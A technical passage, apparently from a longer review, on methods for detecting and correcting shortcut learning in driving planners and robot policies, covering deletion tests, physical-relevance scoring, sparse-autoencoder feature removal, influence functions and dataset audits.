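Lusvarghi and Gozalvez define an object's relevance as its influence on the planner, so mailboxes count as relevant if the planner brakes for every one. This definition suits one of their purposes, deciding which objects a car should use computing power to track. Testing for shortcuts also requires knowing how much the planner *should* depend on each object. That judgement cannot come from the planner or from training data in which mailboxes always accompanied braking. Researchers have obtained it from people, simulators and physical rules.

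### Asking people which road users matter

For *Causal Agents* (2022), Roelofs, Sun and colleagues asked people to watch 20-second recordings from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and mark every road user that influenced the driver of the recording car. Five people labelled each scene, and a road user counted as causal if any of them marked it. This rule was cautious because deleting a true cause by mistake would spoil the test. On average, 13% of road users in a scene were causal. The labellers often disagreed, and 24% of the causal road users had been marked by only one of the five.

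Roelofs and colleagues then deleted road users from the data and gave the altered scenes to three types of network: MultiPath++, SceneTransformer and Wayformer. These networks forecast the path of the car that recorded the data, but they don't control the car. Each outputs six possible paths, and its error is the average distance between the real path and the closest of the six.

Deleting every non-causal road user hardly raised the average error, which went from 0.376 to 0.395 metres for MultiPath++. This was because the error fell in 43.0% of scenes, offsetting most of the increases elsewhere. The average absolute change was 0.141 metres, or 37.5% of the original error. Across the models, this percentage ranged from 25% to 38%.

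This result is easy to overstate, because the test deletes about 87% of the road users in an average scene. Roelofs and colleagues also tried milder deletions, with these results averaged over the models:

| Road users deleted | Average change in error (metres) |
|---|---|
| All causal ones | 0.145 |
| All non-causal ones | 0.131 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |
| As many non-causal ones as there are causal ones | 0.051 |

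When equal numbers of road users were deleted, the networks reacted almost three times as strongly to the loss of causal ones as to the loss of non-causal ones. In most scenes, the error changed very little whichever road users were deleted, but in a few it changed by more than a metre, and sometimes by up to eight. In one scene, SceneTransformer no longer predicted the right turn that the car actually made.

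Roelofs and colleagues offer several explanations. Networks that overfitted their training data were more sensitive to the deletions, which suggests they had learned accidental patterns such as the number of cars in a distant car park. After some deletions the predicted paths ignored the road layout, so the networks may have been inferring where the road was from the other vehicles instead of using the map, which would be a true shortcut. But nearly empty scenes may also have been rare in training, and therefore unfamiliar to the networks.

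Randomly removing some stationary road users from the training scenes reduced the average change from 0.226 to 0.183 metres in one version of MultiPath++, and lowered the error on unaltered scenes from 0.900 to 0.819 metres. This doesn't settle which explanation is right, because removing road users both weakens accidental correlations and trains the model on sparse scenes.

### What the labellers missed

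In the main reply to this work, *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) object that people overlook indirect causes. For example, an elderly pedestrian may make a second pedestrian step aside, and the second may make the car slow down. The labellers were told not to trace such chains. In a queue of five cars, they were to mark only the nearest. Deleting the "non-causal" cars could therefore change what a real driver would have done.

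Their other objection is that people judged road users individually, while the test deleted them in groups. Rahimi and colleagues simulated pedestrians avoiding one another and removed some of them. The pedestrian of interest often changed course when they removed more than two neighbours, even though removing any one of those neighbours alone made no difference.

The simulation also supplies the true effect of each removal. Rahimi and colleagues trained six forecasting networks on it and compared the effects each network predicted with the true ones. The average error was between 0.024 and 0.049 for non-causal neighbours, between 0.330 and 0.723 for direct causes, and between 0.354 and 0.724 for indirect causes. The networks mostly underestimated the influence of real causes. Rahimi and colleagues conclude that responding too little to real causes is a more serious weakness than responding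 too much to irrelevant neighbours.

These figures weaken the claim that forecasting networks rely heavily on irrelevant neighbours. But errors on non-causal neighbours are easier to avoid than errors on causal ones, since a network that ignored every neighbour would score almost perfectly on the first and terribly on the second. The simulated crowd was also much simpler than real traffic, and nothing in it was designed to correlate with the right path without influencing it.

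To correct the underestimation, Rahimi and colleagues trained a network so that its internal summary of the scene changed more when they removed a neighbour with a larger true effect. Training on this task in simulation alongside forecasting on real recordings improved the network's forecasts of real pedestrians, most clearly when real data were scarce.

### Judging relevance by physical rules

Developers can remove a road user and replay the scene in a simulator, but not on a real street. *CADET* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for a replay by calculating whether an object could physically affect the car. The method needs no labels or retraining, so developers can apply it to a finished planner.

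It starts with the influence rᵢ of each object and divides it by the largest influence in the scene, which gives a number Iᵢ between 0 and 1. The physical relevance of the object is

ρᵢ = cᵢ × max(πᵢ, τᵢ) × ωᵢ.

Here c is the detector's confidence that the object is there, and π is how far the object, or its predicted movement, overlaps the corridor the car will drive through. The urgency τ rises toward 1 as a collision gets closer in time, and is 0 for an object that is stationary, off the path or moving away. The weight ω depends on the type of object and is higher for pedestrians and cyclists. The two numbers combine into the score

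PCRᵢ = Iᵢ × (1 − ρᵢ) × (1 + λσᵢ),

where σ measures how much the object's influence varies between conditions such as weather or time of day, and λ sets the weight of that variation. Guo and colleagues flag an object if its score exceeds 0.5. They set the score to zero whenever ρ is at least 0.6, so that the method never flags an object it judges clearly relevant.

Take a mailbox beside the road. Suppose the detector's confidence is 0.8, the overlap with the car's corridor is 0.075 and the type weight is 1. The mailbox is stationary, so its urgency is 0, and

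ρ = 0.8 × 0.075 × 1 = 0.06.

Now suppose that deleting the mailbox moves the plan by 0.42 metres, while deleting the most influential object in the scene, a car ahead, moves it by 0.50 metres. The mailbox's influence is then 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84. With a single scene there is no variation to measure, so σ is 0, and

PCR = 0.84 × (1 − 0.06) = 0.79.

The method flags the mailbox. The car ahead influences the plan more than the mailbox does, but if the car's relevance is 0.78, its score becomes zero.

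### A test with planted shortcuts

Real recordings don't reveal which dependencies are shortcuts, so Guo and colleagues built SpurGen, a set of 400 artificial scenes in sunny, rainy and night conditions. They wrote a mock planner that brakes for vehicles and pedestrians in its way, and planted two shortcuts in it. The planner also brakes for mailboxes in all conditions and for billboards when it is sunny. The 0.84 and 0.06 in the example are the averages for SpurGen's mailboxes. The other objects compare as follows, with the score calculated from the averages and before the rule that protects relevant objects:

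| Object | Influence | Physical relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the way or cutting in | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Pedestrian | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| Tree | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mailbox | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.79 |
| Billboard | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Averaging over all scenes hides the effect of billboards in sunny ones. If billboards are equally common in all three conditions and have no influence in two of them, their average influence in sunny scenes is 0.75, which is high enough to flag them.

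Guo and colleagues compared their score with methods that use only one kind of information. Precision is the share of flagged objects that were shortcuts, and recall is the share of shortcuts the method flagged. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence alone | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Physical relevance alone | 0.19 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
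| Invariance test | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Combined score | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

Flagging every type of object that influences the planner would include the vehicles and pedestrians it should brake for, while flagging every physically irrelevant object would include every tree. The invariance test assumes that true causes have the same effect in all conditions, so it flags influential types of object whose influence differs between conditions. It misses the mailbox, which wrongly affects the planner by the same amount in every condition. It also wrongly flags pedestrians, because the mock planner correctly responds to them with more caution at night.

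The combined score's F1 stayed at or above 0.90 when Guo and colleagues added noise to the objects' positions, speeds and detection confidence. On other versions of the mock planner, F1 ranged from 0.61, where the shortcuts were weak, to 0.96, where they were strong.

These results show that the combination works when the physical rules are right. They provide little evidence of how often the rules are right, because SpurGen's designers labeled objects as causes using much the same criteria, such as whether an object is in the car's way and closing in. Adding noise to the measurements doesn't test the agreement between the rules and those labels. The mock planner's shortcuts also have simple, separate triggers, while a trained network may respond to a combination of objects or to a texture that isn't part of any object.

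The variation term σ was not used in SpurGen because it requires repeated measurements of the same object under different conditions. Guo and colleagues tested it on 2,000 made-up objects, assigning each object's influence, relevance and variation directly. Adding the term raised recall from 0.51 to 0.83. It helped mainly with objects that look physically plausible but influence the plan only under some conditions.

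### An audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then examined SparseDrive, a published planner that works from six cameras. It represents each road user it detects as a list of numbers called a query, and its planning component takes these queries as input. The researchers set one query at a time to zero and reran the planning component. They did this for 4,016 queries in 81 frames of nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives.

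Deleting a physically relevant road user changed SparseDrive's plan by 4.6% on average, and deleting an irrelevant one changed it by 0.5%. The relevant ones were about 9.5 times as influential (calculated from unrounded figures). This suggests that SparseDrive mostly responds to the right road users.

The most influential irrelevant road user in each frame, however, changed the plan by 4.8% on average, about as much as a typical relevant one. If a frame held 40 irrelevant road users, of which 39 changed the plan by 0.4% and one by 4.8%, their average would still be only about 0.5%. The figures are therefore consistent with a planner that relies on one irrelevant object per frame. But the 4.8% is a maximum, chosen from about 50 queries per frame, and it is being compared with a mean. A fairer comparison would be with the most influential relevant road user in each frame, which Guo and colleagues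 do not report.

The combined score flagged 1.63 road users per frame, compared with 2.26 for influence alone. Some of these flags may mark objects that barely affect the plan. The method divides each influence by the largest one in the frame, so some object always has an influence of 1, even on an open road where no deletion moves the plan noticeably. The method flags that object if its relevance is below 0.5. A noise floor like the one for PlanT would prevent this.

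The physical rules can also be wrong about a real street. A pedestrian waiting at a crossing is stationary and outside the car's corridor, so both π and τ are close to 0. Raising the weight for pedestrians makes no difference, because it multiplies a number near zero. A planner that slows down for the waiting pedestrian, as it should, would therefore appear to have a shortcut. The rules also have no term for indirect causes, and they give the wrong relevance when the detector misjudges an object's position or speed. Even in SpurGen, the method occasionally flagged a slow, distant vehicle that was about to cut in.

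### Masking, and a measure that cannot fail

Once the method flags an object, test-time causal masking removes it from the planner's input and recomputes the plan while the car is driving, without changing the network.

Retraining is the usual alternative. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CausalVAD*, build a dictionary of typical driving contexts and use it to apply the backdoor adjustment, which averages over contexts according to how common they are overall:

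P(plan | do(scene)) = Σ P(plan | scene, context) × P(context).

Suppose half of the frames come from a city centre, where the driver brakes in 40% of frames, and half from a suburb, where the driver brakes in 10%. Billboards appear in 90% of the city frames and 10% of the suburban ones, and the driver ignores them. In the recordings, the driver brakes in 37% of frames with a billboard and 13% of frames without one. After the adjustment, both figures are 25%, so the billboard no longer predicts braking. The adjustment works only if the dictionary captures the contexts that create the correlation. Masking does not require knowing these contexts, but it relies on the physical rules.

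Guo and colleagues measure whether masking worked with a stability index. They delete or alter the physically irrelevant objects and subtract the resulting change in the plan from 1, so a planner that ignores those objects scores 1. In SpurGen scenes with a planted shortcut, masking raised the index from 0.46 to about 0.95.

The trouble is that the repair and the measurement act on the same objects. Let S be the objects that the index deletes and F the objects that the repair masks. After the repair, the index compares

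f(scene without F) with f(scene without F or S).

If F and S are the same set, these plans are identical, and the index is 1 for any planner, including one that ignores pedestrians. In SpurGen, for example, masking all physically irrelevant objects (67% of the total) gave a score of 1.00 for every version of the mock planner. Guo and colleagues call this score trivial and warn that the index "alone is gameable". Their own method masks far fewer objects, but it selects the influential members of S, so most of its improvement also follows from the masking itself.

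They therefore add a response index, the share of cases in which the plan changes in the right direction when a true cause changes, such as when the car ahead brakes. In the standard mock planner, the method that masks by influence alone raised stability to 0.97 but cut the response index from 0.69 to 0.17, because it also masked true causes.

Masking every irrelevant object also left the response index at 0.69, so the results don't support Guo and colleagues' claim that only their method raises stability without lowering the response. If the physical rules are right, a developer can remove the shortcut by masking all irrelevant objects, without measuring influence. The influence score is still useful for diagnosis, and using it to mask fewer objects limits the damage when the rules are wrong.

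A more independent check would compare the repaired plan with one known to be right. This would be easy for the mock planner, since switching off the planted shortcuts would show what it does without them. For a real planner, researchers could let it drive in a closed-loop simulation and count collisions and needless stops.

In the SparseDrive audit, masking raised the stability index only from 0.887 to 0.896. Guo and colleagues describe the planner's distance from the human driver's path as unchanged, but it rose from 0.89 to 0.96 metres, and the collision rate rose from 0.00% to 0.08%. Open-loop scores like these are weak evidence of either good or bad driving. More worryingly, the average influence of relevant road users fell by about 30%, from 0.047 to 0.033, although the method had not masked them. Masking one object can evidently change how the network responds to the others.

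### Edited scenes unlike the training data

Any edit can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, as altering the steering angle may have done on nuPlan. The plan may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the deleted object mattered.

The risk depends on the kind of input. PlanT receives a list of road users, and a list with one fewer entry usually still describes an ordinary scene. Setting a query to zeros in SparseDrive is riskier, because the network may never have received such a query when a road user was absent. Guo and colleagues also cleared the planner's memory of earlier frames before each test, so the test conditions differed from normal driving.

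Testing a planner that uses camera images this way requires editing the images. Some earlier work blacked out the object. *What Do They See?* (2026) instead uses an image generator to fill the gap with a plausible background, so that the picture stays close to those the network was trained on. The paper concludes that changes in the output can then be interpreted as responses to the object's removal rather than to the editing. *SparseWAM* (2026) warns that such edits can fail silently by leaving part of the object visible, changing other road users or the road layout, or adding visible flaws. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) therefore has people compare several removal methods before choosing one. It removes the object that each model names when explaining its plan, which also tests whether the explanation matches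 the decision.

A control edit helps distinguish the two explanations. An experimenter could remove a tree of similar size from a similar place, or cut out the mailbox and paint an identical one back in. If these edits change the plan as much as removing the mailbox does, the editing itself probably caused the change. The crossed test for robots avoids most of this problem, but only for a cue the experimenter already knows about.

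An edit can also change which plan is correct. *SparseWAM* includes 400 pairs of images, each containing a dry scene and a copy that software edited to show heavy rain. A careful driver slows down on a wet road, so a planner that keeps exactly the same plan for both images is not necessarily better than one that changes it.

Other tests insert objects. *ExceptionDrive* (2026) adds hazards to real street scenes, and a vision-language model then checks that each hazard is visible, plausible and in conflict with the original plan. A planner that drives on regardless has failed to use a causal feature. Deleting irrelevant objects would not reveal this failure. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests whether 13 models, ten built for driving and three general-purpose, can reason about causes in real scenes as well as plan. Compared with each general-purpose model, a driving model built on the same underlying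 network scored between 2 and 34 percentage points lower on causal questions. The lower scores suggest that training on driving does not by itself teach a model which objects matter, although a wrong answer does not show what a model's plan depends on.

### What an unchanged plan can show

If deleting an object leaves the plan unchanged, the plan did not depend on that object's presence, given everything else in the scene. It might still depend on the object in a different scene. Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, describe a car waiting to turn left at a junction while two other cars approach. Deleting either approaching car changes nothing because the other still blocks the turn, so the test classifies both as irrelevant. Similarly, if a planner brakes for mailboxes and for lamp posts,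 deleting only one of them from a street that has both could leave the plan unchanged.

Lusvarghi and colleagues instead start with an empty road and add one object at a time. Each approaching car then makes the planner stop, so the test identifies both. But adding objects singly misses those that matter only in combination. A car in the next lane may affect the plan only when a slow lorry ahead makes changing lanes useful. That car has no effect alone on an empty road, but deleting it from the full scene would change the plan. Using both tests catches more than using either alone, though neither covers every combination. A scene with 20 objects has 190 pairs and more than a million possible groups.

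A negative result also applies only to the conditions tested. Someone who examined SpurGen's mock planner only in the rain would find that billboards have no influence. A small sample cannot rule out rare failures either. If a shortcut affected 1% of frames, a random sample of 81 frames would have about a 44% chance of containing none of them. Frames from the same drive resemble one another, so the real sample is less informative than a random one.

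Deleting an object tests only whether its presence affects the planner. A planner may need to see a vehicle ahead but judge its speed by its colour. Deleting the vehicle would confirm that it matters, but finding the shortcut would require changing its colour. The SparseDrive audit was also limited to detected road users, and left buildings and the car's own speed unchanged. Guo and colleagues introduce the problem with a planner that slows down near a particular building, but their audit could not have found that dependence or a tendency to copy the car's own motion.

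## Detecting shortcuts inside the network and in the training data

Testing a planner by changing its input covers only the changes someone thinks to make. A developer with the network's weights can also search its activations for a shortcut, and one with the training data can search for the correlation behind the shortcut.

### Attribution maps, probes and interventions

An attribution map gives each part of the input a number that estimates how much that part contributed to the output. For a camera image, the numbers form a heat map. Many methods calculate the numbers from the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. One pass backward through the network gives the gradient for every pixel, so these maps take little compute to produce.

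The effect of a slight change can differ greatly from the effect of removing something. Suppose, as an invented example, that a planner's braking command is

b = min(1, 3v),

where v is the brightness of the brake light, from 0 to 1. When the light is fully on, dimming it slightly has no effect, so its gradient is zero and the map leaves it blank. Yet switching the light off would reduce b from 1 to 0. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, reduce this kind of error by averaging the gradient over ten evenly spaced values between the original and its replacement. In the example, the gradient is 3 at four of those values and 0 at the other six. The average is 1.2, close to the true effect of 1.

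Even an accurate saliency map shows only which parts of the input the network is sensitive to. A bright patch over a car ahead could reflect the car's position, its colour or its brake lights.

A probe, as explained earlier, can find a concept that plays no part in the decision. Suppose a layer holds two numbers: h₁ is 1 when a pedestrian is ahead, and h₂ is 1 when the brake light is on. The next layer calculates

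braking score = 4h₁ + 0h₂ − 2.

A probe can read the light from h₂ without error, but changing h₂ never changes the score. A probe could even seem to find the light in a network without h₂. In the earlier recording with ten stops, the light and the braking agree in 98% of frames, so if a pedestrian is ahead exactly when the driver brakes, a probe that reads only h₁ will be 98% accurate about the light.

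Probes and other statistical detectors can also raise false alarms. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for auditing the numerical summaries that networks make of medical images, compares 12 detection methods on artificial data. Three reported a shortcut when there was none. Requiring at least seven methods to agree removed these false alarms, but only five detected the weakest shortcut tested, so this rule would have missed it. The toolkit also found that a network's summaries of chest X-rays clearly separate male from female patients. That makes sex available as a shortcut, but does not show that any diagnosis depends on it.

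Testing for dependence requires an intervention on the activations. Let m be a number that describes the decision, such as the braking score, and let a be an internal activation. The effect of replacing a with the value a′ is

effect = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x).

The replacement can be zero, an average value, or the value from another input. In the example, setting h₂ to 0 has no effect, while setting h₁ to 0 lowers the score from 2 to −2.

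An intervention can also damage more than its target. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) counts the removal of a concept as successful only if it degrades the behaviour that depends on the concept and leaves other behaviour unchanged. If erasing the brake light from a network also makes the car steer badly, the result is weak evidence of why it braked. The paper adds that such experiments show whether a network uses a concept, but not how.

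### Splitting activations into readable features

Intervening is harder when one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations x as a sum of more specific features:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each v is a fixed direction in activation space, and each f is the strength of that feature for the current input. The constant b is the same for every input, and ε is the part of x that the autoencoder does not reproduce. Training penalises large errors and large total feature strength, so only a few features are active at once. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many features as there were numbers in x.

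Suppose two neurons represent a pedestrian by the direction (0.8, −0.6) and a brake light by (0.6, 0.8). When both are present, the activations are their sum, (1.4, 0.2). Setting the second neuron to zero leaves (1.4, 0), which keeps 84% of the light signal and increases the pedestrian signal by 12%. Removing the light feature instead leaves (0.8, −0.6), the pedestrian alone.

Marks and colleagues use such features in a method called SHIFT, which removes unwanted cues from a classifier even when the training data doesn't distinguish them from the intended ones. They trained a classifier to predict profession from the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They used SHIFT to estimate which features contributed most to the classifier's accuracy, and it identified 67. The experimenters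 looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly and the words it made more or less likely, then judged 55 of the features irrelevant to profession and set them to zero.

They tested the result on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. A classifier that ignores gender should agree with it about half the time on these data. The last column gives the accuracy for whichever of the four groups did worst, and all figures are percentages:

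| Classifier | Correct profession | Agrees with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| After SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The retraining used the original data, in which gender still perfectly predicted profession, but the classifier could no longer use the removed features. SHIFT therefore nearly matched training on balanced data without any examples of male nurses or female professors. A person's judgement of what is relevant to a profession supplied the information those examples would have provided.

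The same procedure failed with ordinary neurons because the experimenters could interpret hardly any of them. When they instead used the balanced data to choose which 55 neurons to remove, worst-group accuracy reached only 41.5%.

SHIFT depends on the quality of the autoencoder. The unexplained part ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variation in the activations, and nobody can inspect a shortcut hidden there. SHIFT also depends on a reviewer recognising what each feature represents. This is easy for gendered words, but a feature that responds to a combination of road texture and camera angle might look meaningless.

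### Muting units linked to a known shortcut

If developers already suspect a particular cue, they can select features by how strongly they correlate with it. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues do this in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They train an autoencoder on the last layer before an image classifier's output, label a small set of images by whether the cue is present, and rank the autoencoder's units by their correlation with those labels. They then mute the top 1% of units and pass the reconstructed activations to the unchanged output layer, which produces the corrected classification.

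They tested this on skin lesions, where half of the benign images but only 0.5% of the malignant ones show a coloured bandage, and on Waterbirds, where the background matches the type of bird in 95% of training images. For comparison, they used one method that retrains the last layer and another that trains on equal numbers from each group. These are worst-group accuracies in per cent, with 25 labelled images from each of the four groups:

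| Images and network | Unchanged | Muting | Retrained last layer | Equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, ResNet50 | 33.5 | 74.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| Skin lesions, AlexNet | 38.6 | 52.8 | 47.0 | 45.2 |
| Waterbirds, ResNet50 | 67.9 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2 | 41.2 | 58.4 | 53.1 |

Muting improved every network, but both alternatives outperformed it for AlexNet on Waterbirds. With 200 labelled images per group, they also outperformed muting for AlexNet on skin lesions.

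If bandages appeared only on benign lesions in the labelled images, a unit that recognised benign lesions would also correlate with bandages, and muting it would remove useful information. Ahsan and colleagues avoid this by using balanced groups. The method worked about as well when all the labelled images came from one class, such as benign lesions with and without bandages.

A driving version could compare braking frames with the brake light on to braking frames with it off. In the recording with ten stops, the light is off in only ten of the 200 braking frames, so even a long recording may contain few useful comparisons.

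Accuracy stayed roughly level until Ahsan and colleagues had muted more than 70% of the units. This makes the method easy to tune, but it also suggests that many units have little influence on the classifier. To test whether the choice of units matters, researchers can compare muting the suspected units with muting the same number of others. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports such a comparison for a language model trained on clinical text. Blocking features related to artefacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse.

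All three studies edited classifiers. Experimenters have also intervened on activations in planners, for instance to redirect the Sokoban agent and to block one route by which instructions reached π0.5's arm movements. Those experiments did not use autoencoder features. To adapt SHIFT to a planner, a developer would first have to choose a number to explain, such as the difference between two trajectories' scores. After editing the planner, the developer would need to test it in closed loop.

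Removing whole features also works better for some shortcuts than for others. For example, removing every feature that represents the car's speed might fix the inertia problem but would prevent the planner from using speed properly.

### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Influence functions estimate how a trained network would change if one training example counted slightly more or less, without retraining the network for each example.

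Suppose an imitator has a single adjustable weight and always outputs the average steering angle of its demonstrations. The four demonstrations are 0, 0, 0 and 8 degrees, so the output is 2 degrees. The last demonstration is 6 degrees above the output and makes up a quarter of the data, so the influence function estimates that removing it would lower the output by 6 / 4 = 1.5 degrees. Retraining without it would actually lower the output by 2 degrees. With 120 demonstrations, the estimate for this imitator would be within 1% of the true change.

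Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, apply the idea to a robot's success at a task instead of its error on a dataset. Let J be the average result of a run, counting a success as 1 and a failure as −1. The effect on J of giving demonstration ξ a little more weight is

influence(ξ) = −∇J · H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ).

Here ∇ℓ(ξ) describes how the network's error on that demonstration changes with its weights. H describes the curvature of the error on all the data as the weights change, so H⁻¹∇ℓ(ξ) gives the shift in the weights, apart from its sign. ∇J describes how that shift would affect success.

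Nobody can calculate ∇J directly, because it depends on how the real world responds to the robot. Agia and colleagues estimate it by letting the robot attempt the task. For each run, they add up how much a demonstration raised or lowered the log probability of each action the robot took. They multiply the sum by 1 if the run succeeded and by −1 if it failed, then average over runs. A demonstration gets a low score if it made actions that led to failure more likely. If a demonstration's sums were 2 in a successful run and 3 in each of two failed runs, its score would be (2 − 3 − 3) / 3, or about −1.3.

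### The bookshelf experiment

Agia and colleagues tested the method on a robot arm that pulls a book from a shelf. If the book stands alone, the robot can pull it out horizontally. If another book lies on top, the robot has to use a vertical pulling motion so that the upper book does not fall. The training data contained 120 demonstrations:

| Target book | Background | Pull | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
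| Alone | White | Horizontal | 60 |
| Under another book | White | Vertical | 20 |
| Under another book | Dark | Vertical | 40 |

The rule "pull horizontally if the background is white, otherwise vertically" fits 100 of the 120 demonstrations, while a rule based on the upper book fits all of them. Yet the trained robot often pulled horizontally against the white background when another book lay on top. In earlier experiments, classifiers also relied on a feature that was easy to extract over one that predicted better.

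The robot succeeded in 44% of 25 tests, all with a white background. Agia and colleagues then used influence scores to remove half of the demonstrations. The scores singled out horizontal pulls in front of the white background, and a robot trained on the rest succeeded in 84% of tests. With 25 tests per robot, a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

A rival method called Demo-SCORE trains a classifier to distinguish scenes in successful runs from those in failed ones, then keeps the demonstrations that look like successes. The classifier appears to have linked failure to the upper book instead of the background. The upper book could distinguish successes from failures, whereas the background was white in every test. Discarding the 20 demonstrations with an upper book and a white background would make the shortcut worse, because every remaining demonstration with a white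 background would show a horizontal pull.

Methods that rate the quality of demonstrations also helped little. They rated the horizontal pulls, which varied less between demonstrations, above the vertical pulls, although both were correct.

Removing demonstrations cannot add a combination that the data lacks. No demonstration showed a book standing alone against a dark background, so the corrected robot might still pull such a book vertically. Every demonstration with a dark background used a vertical pull, so any selection that keeps both backgrounds and both kinds of pull also keeps some correlation between them.

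Influence scores only rank demonstrations, so a person still has to identify the shortcut by working out what the harmful ones have in common. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents the technique as a way to diagnose failures as well as to choose data. Diagnosis is easy in the bookshelf example because its designers knew about the correlation in advance, but in a large dataset, harmful demonstrations might share dozens of irrelevant details.

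The estimates also depend on approximations. The robot's network was a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into a movement step by step, so the probability of an action is hard to calculate. With an obvious substitute based on the training error, the demonstrations rated most influential rarely resembled what the robot was doing, so Agia and colleagues instead used the size of the noise that the network predicts.

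In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and after 50 to 100 on a harder one. The calculation takes about as much computation as training the policy, and it ignores interactions between demonstrations, such as when two are valuable separately but redundant together. The method also doesn't determine how many demonstrations to remove. On one simulated task, removing almost any of them made the robot perform worse.

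Unlike Demo-SCORE, the method can learn from failures alone. In another experiment, a robot had learned from 80 demonstrations of sliding a bin under a shelf and 40 of lifting it into position first. After the experimenters changed the bin's weight distribution, the robot kept sliding it and failed every time, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to compare with the failures. Influence scores traced the failures to the sliding demonstrations, and removing many of those raised the success rate to at least 84%. Training π0 on the selected data also made it more successful, so developers may be able to select data with a small policy before training a larger one.

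### Auditing a dataset before training

Developers can also look for likely shortcuts before they train anything. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) presents an auditing framework called G-AUDIT, which ranks the attributes recorded with a dataset by how well each could predict the label and how detectable it is in the input. An attribute needs both properties to become a shortcut. For example, the date of a recording might predict the right action well, but a network cannot use the date if nothing in the images reveals it.

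Drenkow and colleagues designed the framework for medical data, but the bookshelf example shows how the idea could apply to a planner. With two equally common pulls, there is one bit of uncertainty about which one is chosen. In the 120 demonstrations, knowing whether the background is white or dark removes 0.46 bits of that uncertainty. The background also fills much of the image, so a network could detect it easily. An audit could therefore have flagged the background before the robot's first attempt, if somebody had recorded its colour.

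Such an audit can flag possible shortcuts but can't confirm them. The upper book would rank even higher than the background because it removes the whole bit of uncertainty, yet it is the feature the robot should use. An irrelevant attribute can also outrank a true cause, as the previous action did in the MountainCar data. Someone still has to decide which attributes ought to affect the action.

A version for planning logs would need several additions:

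- The logs would have to record possible shortcuts, including the location, weather, camera, recording session, human operator and previous actions.
- A trajectory is not a single label, so the auditors would have to group trajectories into decisions such as stopping, turning or changing lane.
- Moments when the decision changes would need separate statistics, because an average over all frames hides the errors of a planner that copies the previous action.
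- The auditors would need to compare situations in which the causal features are the same. Otherwise, a correlate of a pedestrian would look useful just because pedestrians are a reason to brake.
- Data for estimating detectability would have to come from different drives than the data for checking it, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.

Even then, the audit would cover only situations the expert encountered. It could identify the previous action as a possible shortcut, but it could not predict how often the planner's own mistakes would lead to failure.

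### What each method requires

The methods suit developers with different kinds of access:

| Method | Needs a named suspect? | Needs the network's weights? | Data needed | Needs trial runs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based attribution map | No | Yes | The input to explain | No |
| Probe | Yes | Yes | Examples labelled for the suspect | No |
| Muting correlated units | Yes | Yes | Training data and a small labelled set | No |
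| SHIFT | No, but a person must judge features | Yes | Labelled training data, plus text for interpreting features | No |
| Influence functions in CUPID | No | Yes | All demonstrations under review | Yes |
| Dataset audit | No, but needs a list of attributes | No | Training data with recorded attributes | No |

Some methods do not require users to name a suspected shortcut in advance, but a person must still recognise the shortcut in the texts that activate a feature, a group of harmful demonstrations or a ranked list of attributes. A company that buys a planner without its weights or training data cannot use any of the methods in the table. It can only change the planner's inputs and observe what it does.

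## Comparison with classifiers and reward models

SHIFT, unit muting and dataset audits come from research on classifiers, where most work on shortcut learning has been done. Unlike a planner's actions, a classifier's answers don't affect its next input, so some of the findings apply only partly to planners.

### The general account

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. They sort rules by how far they generalise:

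- Some rules fail even on the training data.
- Overfitting rules fit the training data but fail on new data from the same source.
- Shortcuts work on new data from the same source but fail on data that differ systematically.
- The intended rule works on all of these.

In one demonstration, a small network learned to tell stars from moons. The training images always showed stars in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network classified new images with the same layout well, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the two classes, so the training data did not determine which rule the network should learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in an image, could not have learned the position rule.

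Geirhos and colleagues list the "Clever Hans effect" among the older names for shortcut learning. Hans was a horse, and Bachmann and Nagarajan named their cheat after him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans gave the right answers only when he could see a questioner who knew them. Pfungst's experiment separated the task from the cue that usually went with it, as a crossed test does for a robot.

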